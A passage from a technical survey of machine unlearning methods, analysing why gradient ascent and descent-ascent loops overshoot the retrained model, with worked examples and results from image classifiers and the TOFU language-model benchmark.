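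*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) derives a parameter selection rule from the influence update of Warnecke and colleagues. That update divides by the curvature, so it takes the largest steps on parameters in flat regions of the loss. The method selects those parameters and avoids inverting the full Hessian. It keeps the influence update's useful focus on flat regions, but also its sensitivity to leftover gradients in flat directions.

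## What happens when the update is repeated

A descent-ascent loop repeats the update

θ ← θ − η(ḡ_R − ḡ_F)

and recomputes both mean gradients at each new θ. NegGrad uses ascent on the removed data alone. NegGrad+ adds descent on the retained data, usually with a separate weight for each part, and papers on language models call the unweighted version gradient difference. Some implementations alternate between a few passes of ascent and a few of descent.

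Only the first step, taken at an exact optimum, matches a step of retraining, apart from its length and the treatment of the penalty. In the mean example, where removing the 10 should take θ from 4 to 2, the averaged direction is 8 for every value of θ, so each update lowers θ by the same amount. The table uses η = 0.1.

| Steps | NegGrad | Loop with averaged losses | Loop with summed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
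| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 2.40 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −5.56 | −4.00 | −1.36 |
| Limit | −∞ | −∞ | −2.00 |

All three versions pass close to the target and keep going. The summed loop does eventually stop, but at −2, twice as far from the target as the original model. It stops because the three retained points add more upward curvature than the one removed point subtracts.

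### Random removals

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the most detailed case against these loops. They first argue from the bound for randomly removed data that a method which keeps lowering accuracy on such data must damage the model.

The bound supports a weaker conclusion, that ascent does damage once accuracy on the removed images falls below that of a retrained network. A network that has memorised its training images may recognise nearly all the removed ones, while a retrained network recognises about 92 per cent, as in the CIFAR-10 test by Di and colleagues. Some ascent is then correct. The bound is also weak for small removals. With a five-point gap, it is 16 per cent for 500 examples, and for 100 examples it exceeds 100 per cent and so rules out nothing.

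### The logistic-regression result

In their second argument, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose training examples fall into groups, each with its own feature and therefore its own weight w. The loss on an example is e^(−w), which is easier to analyse than the logistic loss, and the penalty is λw²/2. They compare the weight after ordinary training, after retraining, and at the end of a descent-ascent loop. In a range of cases, they find, the loop's final weight and the retrained weight lie on opposite sides of the original one. Every step of the loop then moves the model further from the retrained one, so early stopping can't help.

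The range depends on what share of a group the removal takes. Let R and F be the numbers of retained and removed examples in the whole dataset, N their sum, and a the ratio of removed to retained examples within the group. The proof covers

F²/(R(N + F)) ≤ a ≤ F/R.

The result applies only if the group loses more than a very small share, but no more than its proportional share. Suppose a company removes 100 of 1,000 examples, and 95 examples remain in one group. The result then applies if the company removed between 1 and 10 examples from that group.

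In the case where it removed 5, with λ = 0.01, the group's share of the data rises from 10 per cent in the original set to 10.6 per cent in the retained set, so retraining should raise its weight slightly, from 1.746 to 1.780. The loop lowers the weight to 1.387.

The penalty causes this. At the original weight, the mean loss on the retained data pushes w up with a force of 0.0184, and the penalty pushes it down with a force of 0.0175, so retraining would increase w. Ascent on the removed data reduces the upward force by 0.0087 but leaves the penalty at full strength, so the net force is downward.

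Without the penalty, the first step moves w in the right direction, but repeating the update makes w grow without limit. The upward force on the first step is 0.0097, ten times the force in retraining, as the identity for averaged losses predicts when one tenth of the data is removed. With a learning rate of 1, w passes 1.780 on the fourth step and keeps growing because there is no penalty to counter the upward force.

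If a group instead loses more than its share of examples, the loop lowers its weight too far. When the company removes 20 of the 100 examples in a group, and 100 overall as before, retraining lowers the weight to 1.671. The loop lowers it past that value and past zero, towards minus infinity. Once the weight is negative, the model misclassifies all 80 retained examples in the group.

If a group loses exactly its proportional share of the data, retraining leaves its weight unchanged, but repeating the update drives the weight to zero. The error then equals the original weight, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. For a group with a tenth of the data, the error is 1.75 with λ = 0.01 and 5.25 with λ = 0.0001. An alternating loop can be worse. If both the ascent and descent steps include the penalty, it is counted twice, and in the example with 5 removed examples the force in the wrong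 direction more than triples.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failure to correlation between the removed and the retained data, and they find a similar range of failures for two groups whose features overlap. Correlation determines where the retrained model lies, but it can't make a correctly built first step move away from that model. The contraction argument holds however strongly the two sets are correlated.

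### An example that fine-tuning cannot repair

Fine-tuning on the retained data after running the loop does not always undo the harm. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small non-convex counterexample. Its data points lie at four positions on a line, and a classifier with two parameters takes the position x and its square as inputs.

| Position | Label | Copies in the training data | Copies after removal |
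|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Positive | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Positive | 4 | 2 |

No setting of the two parameters classifies all four positions correctly. The original model misclassifies only the single point at 3 and gets 13 of 14 right. Retraining without two of the copies at 4 produces a model that misclassifies the same point and gets 11 of 12 right, so leaving the original model unchanged would almost perfectly match retraining.

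In the loop, the two removed copies at position 4 cancel the two retained ones, so that position no longer affects the loop's objective. The best solution to that objective classifies the point at 3 correctly but misclassifies the two retained points at position 4, so it gets only 10 of the 12 retained points right. The retraining objective has a local minimum there, so later descent on the retained data settles into it and never returns to the better solution.

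The cancellation is exact because the example sums the losses. With averaged losses, each of the 2 removed points would count six times as much as each of the 12 retained ones, and the loop would push the model to misclassify position 4. In both versions, the original model is close to the right answer and would stay close after a small enough first step; the problem comes from running the loop to its end.

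Using different learning rates for ascent and descent would avoid this particular outcome, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues reply that one can build a similar counterexample for any fixed ratio between the two rates. For instance, if the ascent rate is twice the descent rate, removing one of the copies instead of two has the same effect.

### Tests on image classifiers

To see how often the loops fail in practice, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran them on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested nine removal sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three sets were random, and they chose the other six using a matrix that estimates how strongly each training image affects the predictions on every other one. For these six, they took images that lie far along the matrix's first or second principal component, which have strong and similar effects on the network.

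For each set, they tried 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for ascent and 48 settings for descent-ascent, and plotted every result instead of only the best. They scored each setting by the 95th percentile of KLoM over images, because an average can look good despite a few large errors.

Most runs either left the network close to the original or ruined it. When the removed images were chosen by the first principal component, no run showed signs of unlearning. When they were chosen by the second, some descent-ascent runs improved the score on the removed images without ruining the network, but removing 0.2 per cent of the data this way took about a quarter as much computation as retraining. Success was less likely when more images were removed or when the images were more influential.

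With 10 random images, some ascent runs appeared to succeed. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion, because those runs can be identified only by comparison with retrained networks. A company without such networks would have to guess both the learning rate and the stopping time. The experiments used batches of 64 images, so one pass over 10 images is a single ascent step. The grid therefore includes the deletion form of the corrective update at seven learning rates. The paper does not discuss those runs separately, so it is unclear whether the apparent successes were single steps.

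The choice of dataset also affects how well an unlearning method appears to work. MNIST contains so many near-duplicates that retraining without 10 per cent of the images produces almost the same network. The retrained network's KLoM distance from the original was 1.79 on the removed images and 1.71 on unseen ones. Any method that barely changes the original network will therefore score well on MNIST.

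### Missing targets

Because of the missing targets problem, the loop has no natural stopping point. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with SCRUB, a widely used method that pushes the model away from its old outputs on the removed data and holds it to them on the retained data. They tracked the model's outputs on individual CIFAR-10 images during a run. The outputs came closest to the retrained model's at different times for different images, and many then moved past them, so no single stopping time was right for all the images.

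The customer's emails would have the same problem. The loss on the digits has to rise a lot, but the loss on the greeting should hardly change, because thousands of other emails contain the same words. Ascent on the whole email raises both losses. In a less technical account, Georgiev, Park and colleagues make this point about removing Harry Potter from a language model. Much of the text is ordinary English that the model could have learned from other books, so even after a perfect removal it might still complete some passages.

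The target for retained examples can be uncertain too. A model retrained without the removed data may do worse on a retained image that resembles the removed ones. In that case, using descent to keep the loss on that image low works against matching the retrained model.

For a convex loss, the company could stop where the gradient residual is smallest, but Georgiev and colleagues see no obvious way to extend this rule to deep networks.

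Their solution is to estimate the targets. They first assume that a retrained model's outputs are available for the removed examples and a sample of the retained ones, then train the original model to match those outputs by squared error. The objective now has its minimum at the target. In the mean example, it would be ½(θ − 2)², and descent would stop at 2. If the original model fits its data exactly under squared error, the first step on the removed examples is the corrective update, with the retrained model's outputs as the corrected labels.

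On image classifiers, this matching took less than 5 per cent of the computation needed for full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60 per cent of its usual time to score as well on the removed images. A sample of about 4 per cent of the training data was enough to preserve most predictions on the retained data. The removed images also tended to stay unlearned as training continued, so the stopping time mattered far less than with SCRUB.

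Since the real outputs would require retraining, Georgiev and colleagues predict them. For each input x, they fit a linear model that gives every training example i a coefficient β_i(x), its estimated contribution to the output on x. The predicted output without the removed data is

f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the removed examples.

The coefficients have to include the effects of removed examples on one another. Subtracting only each example's effect on itself was enough for random removals, but it left large errors when the removed images resembled each other, because each image supported the model's predictions on the others.

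To fit these coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 networks on random subsets of the data. They leave this computation out of their comparison because it is done only once. If training each of 1,000 networks takes as much computation as one retraining, and each removal then saves 95 per cent of a retraining, the savings match the initial computation after about 1,050 requests. TRAK, an estimator based on influence functions, needs a thousandth of the computation. Its results were less accurate but still better than those of the earlier methods.

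Another experiment ran the loop in a setting where the missing target is not an obstacle in principle. The model was a linear regression with a squared-length penalty and 400 weights, trained on 100 examples, 5 of which were then removed. Descent-ascent approached the retrained model quickly at first and then diverged. Descent on the retained data converged slowly. Less than 0.01 per cent of the required change lay in directions that the retained inputs span, so in practice only the penalty moved the weights towards the target. With a penalty 100 times as strong, descent became slightly faster than matching. The removed data thus contain useful information about how to reach the retrained model, and descent-ascent benefits from it for a few steps.

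### Damage near the removed data

An average over all images can hide which ones repeated updates harm most. Dolgova and Stich compared unlearned and retrained models example by example and found the largest errors close to the removed data. When they removed the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier by gradient ascent, the digits whose internal representations were most similar to 9 lost the most accuracy.

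Linear regression shows why. The gradient on a removed example with inputs x_f is a multiple of x_f, so any number of ascent steps on that example changes the weights only along x_f. The prediction for another input x_q then changes in proportion to the dot product x_q · x_f. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for a large dataset, the expected extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is

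c (x_q · x_f)² σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and c depends on the removed example, the step size and the number of steps. For inputs of length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the removed one suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

Repeating the ascent step preserves the pattern of damage across examples but increases its size. With the loss ½(prediction − label)², each step multiplies the error on the removed example by 1 + η‖x_f‖². If that factor is 1.1, the error is 10 per cent larger after one step, 2.6 times as large after ten and 117 times as large after fifty. This growth carries over to similar examples in proportion to their overlap with the removed example.

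If a customer asks a company to remove a photograph and the company repeats the update too many times, the people most at risk are those who look like the customer. The model might become much less accurate for them even if its overall accuracy falls by only a fraction of a percentage point.

Dolgova and Stich suggest using a small network to label the removed examples, which reduces this kind of damage. In tests that removed part of a CIFAR-100 class, a ResNet-8 trained on similar retained images supplied the labels for a ResNet-56. This brought the larger network much closer to a retrained one, especially near the removed images.

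### Which features remain

Matching outputs may still leave a model with the wrong internal features. In the artificial example by Dolgova and colleagues, retraining replaces a shortcut with a product of two inputs, but training on random labels never does. If a share s of the data is removed, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's settles at (1 − s)/(2s) under random-label training, with or without fine-tuning on retained data. When 1 per cent of the data is removed, this ratio is 49.5, whereas under retraining it goes to zero.

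They then looked for such differences in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, after removing 20 per cent of its data. They define a feature as a pattern of responses across a set of images that recurs in independently trained networks. The feature gap in the table measures how much of the retrained networks' features is missing. To measure accuracy, they froze each network and trained a new output layer on top of it to recognise flowers.

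| Network | Feature gap | Accuracy on flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence update | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4 |

After NegGrad+, the network's features were about three times as far from the retrained network's as the original network's were. The influence update seems to have changed almost nothing, which is better on this measure. This gap does not predict accuracy perfectly, since NegGrad+ had a slightly larger gap than fine-tuning but did better on flowers. But when Dolgova and colleagues directly restored missing features and removed surplus ones, the networks generally behaved more like retrained ones in later training, which suggests the features were part of the cause.

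Differences in features matter if a company continues to train the model. Dolgova and colleagues prove that two networks with identical outputs but different features can disagree after a single gradient step on their output layers. A test of outputs on the day of the removal would not detect the difference in features.

### Why language models collapse

A language model's loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that text. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so ascent can always increase it further. The steps don't shrink either, so the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove this linear growth for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal removed inputs.

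The result comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model is first trained on all the authors and then has to unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data can't contain facts about them. The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one on the removed questions. A value above 0.05 means the test did not detect a difference.

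When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. For larger removals, it never reached 0.05. The model's general ability dropped towards zero, and its answers turned into gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the loss on the removed data. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a removed answer and p₀ the probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average of

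(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive number. This loss can't fall below zero, whereas the loss that ascent minimises has no lower limit. The gradient of NPO is the ascent gradient multiplied by the weight

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the original model, p equals p₀ and the weight is 1, so the first NPO step is the ordinary ascent step and the same justification applies. If β is 1 and p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, the weight is about 0.02, so an answer the model has already stopped giving has little further effect. In the logistic-regression setting, the distance from the original model under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a thousand steps move the model about 7 units instead of 1,000.

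Minimizing the NPO loss still does not produce the retrained model. The loss is lowest when p, the probability of the removed answer, is zero, but a retrained model would give that answer some small positive probability. NPO passes that probability more slowly than gradient ascent does, so the stopping time matters less.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, NPO with descent on the retained data was the only method that removed 10 per cent of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's general ability. Increasing the weight on the retained loss improved both scores at first, perhaps because it preserved the form of a sensible answer while NPO changed the facts. Forget quality fell again once the weight exceeded about 2. They plotted each method at the point of its best forget quality, which nobody can identify without a retrained model. A small removal also passes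 the test more easily, because the test has less power to detect a difference with 40 questions than with several hundred.

### Current results on TOFU

More recent tests are less favourable. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 unlearning methods, including gradient difference and NPO, on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When they removed 10 per cent of the authors from the smallest model, all 14 methods failed the forget-quality test, with a best p-value of about 0.001. Plain ascent, tested separately, destroyed the model's general ability within tens of steps.

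The other methods mostly stopped too early. For each removed answer, Yin and colleagues found the position where the model was least certain and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which pushed the margin below the retrained model's only by ruining the model's general ability.

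Their explanation is that descent on the retained data keeps the probability of the removed answers from falling further. The questions about retained and removed authors use similar wording, and about 44 per cent of word pairs in the removed data also occur in the retained data. With NPO, the gradient that lowers a removed answer's probability shrinks as that probability falls, while descent on the retained data continues to raise it. The two effects balance before the model reaches the retrained level, and more training with the same loss does not change that. The ascent gradient in gradient difference does not shrink in this way, so they have to assume that such a balance exists.

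Stopping early makes the removed facts easy to recover. After fine-tuning on 20 of the removed questions, the models' answers to the other removed questions had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A retrained model would also learn something from 20 examples, so not all of this overlap is due to failed removal.

Yin and colleagues add a loss that keeps lowering the margin until it reaches the retrained model's, which reduced the score after fine-tuning to 0.18. But the method overshot badly. On the smallest model, the margins ended an average of 31 log units below the retrained ones, general ability fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and only 2 of the 14 methods passed the forget-quality test. The overshoot also made removed answers suspiciously unlikely, so a membership inference attacker could reverse its guesses, and the attack's average distance from chance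 hardly changed, from 0.33 to 0.32.

These numbers come from a benchmark in which models of up to 8 billion parameters learned the removed facts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. They do not show how repeating the update would affect a fact that a much larger model learned in its original training.

### Repairs to the loop

The simplest repair gives ascent less weight than descent. Tran and Woo use a learning rate for ascent that is a fraction c of the rate for descent. With averaged losses, the mean example then stops at

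θ = (2 − 10c)/(1 − c),

which is 1.11 for c = 0.1 and 1.92 for c = 0.01. Reweighting therefore gives the loop a stopping point near the target if the retained data supply enough curvature. It leaves the first direction correct when there is no penalty, since both gradients point along the same line at the optimum. But it reaches the exact target only when c is zero, and then it is ordinary fine-tuning, with all the difficulties of fine-tuning in flat directions.

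A fixed weight on the ascent term can't work because the right weight changes as θ moves. Suppose the removed point's weight u in the mean example falls gradually from 1 to 0. The best θ for each u is (6 + 10u)/(3 + u), which falls from 4 to 2. At u = 0.5 it is 3.14, where the summed retained gradient is 3.43 and the removed gradient is −6.86. Ascent on the removed point with half weight is then exactly the same step as descent on the retained data. If the ascent weight always equaled u, the two steps would match along the whole path, and the ascent term would vanish at the target.

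Huang and colleagues assume that the updates follow a path of minima, since they treat every intermediate model as an exact minimum. Following this path keeps the gradients in balance. Their curvature-aware direction addresses a separate error by using the inverse Hessian to turn a correct gradient into a displacement of the right proportions.

A third repair, like *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, keeps only the part of the ascent step at right angles to the retained gradient. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, calculate it as

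q = ḡ_F − [(ḡ_F · ḡ_R)/‖ḡ_R‖²] ḡ_R.

A step of length ρ along q changes the retained loss by at most Mρ²/2, where M is an upper bound on the curvature. The method shifts the parameters along q and computes the gradient of the retained loss at the shifted point. It then returns to the original parameters and applies both a correction based on that gradient and a longer step along q.

The two gradients pointed in broadly similar directions in every setting measured, most strongly for random removals and on TOFU, even though q is zero at an exact optimum without a penalty. Unfinished training can cause this, since more training would lower the loss on both sets. A penalty can cause it even at the optimum, because it keeps the weights from reaching values that would fit both sets better.

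In that situation, the projection can restore the right first direction. If ḡ_R is (1, 0) and ḡ_F is (1, 0.5), plain ascent mostly raises the loss on everything. The identity for averaged losses gives a step along ḡ_F − ḡ_R = (0, 0.5), which is also the value of q. The two agree whenever the removed gradient has the same component along ḡ_R as ḡ_R itself, roughly as expected for a large random removal. For other removals they differ, and the projection then protects the retained loss but does not follow the path of retraining.

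The method came closest to the retrained models' accuracy in all the paper's image tests, which used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On TOFU and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, it was competitive with other methods but not clearly better. The projection doesn't determine how far the loss on each removed example should rise, so somebody still has to choose the step length and the number of repetitions.
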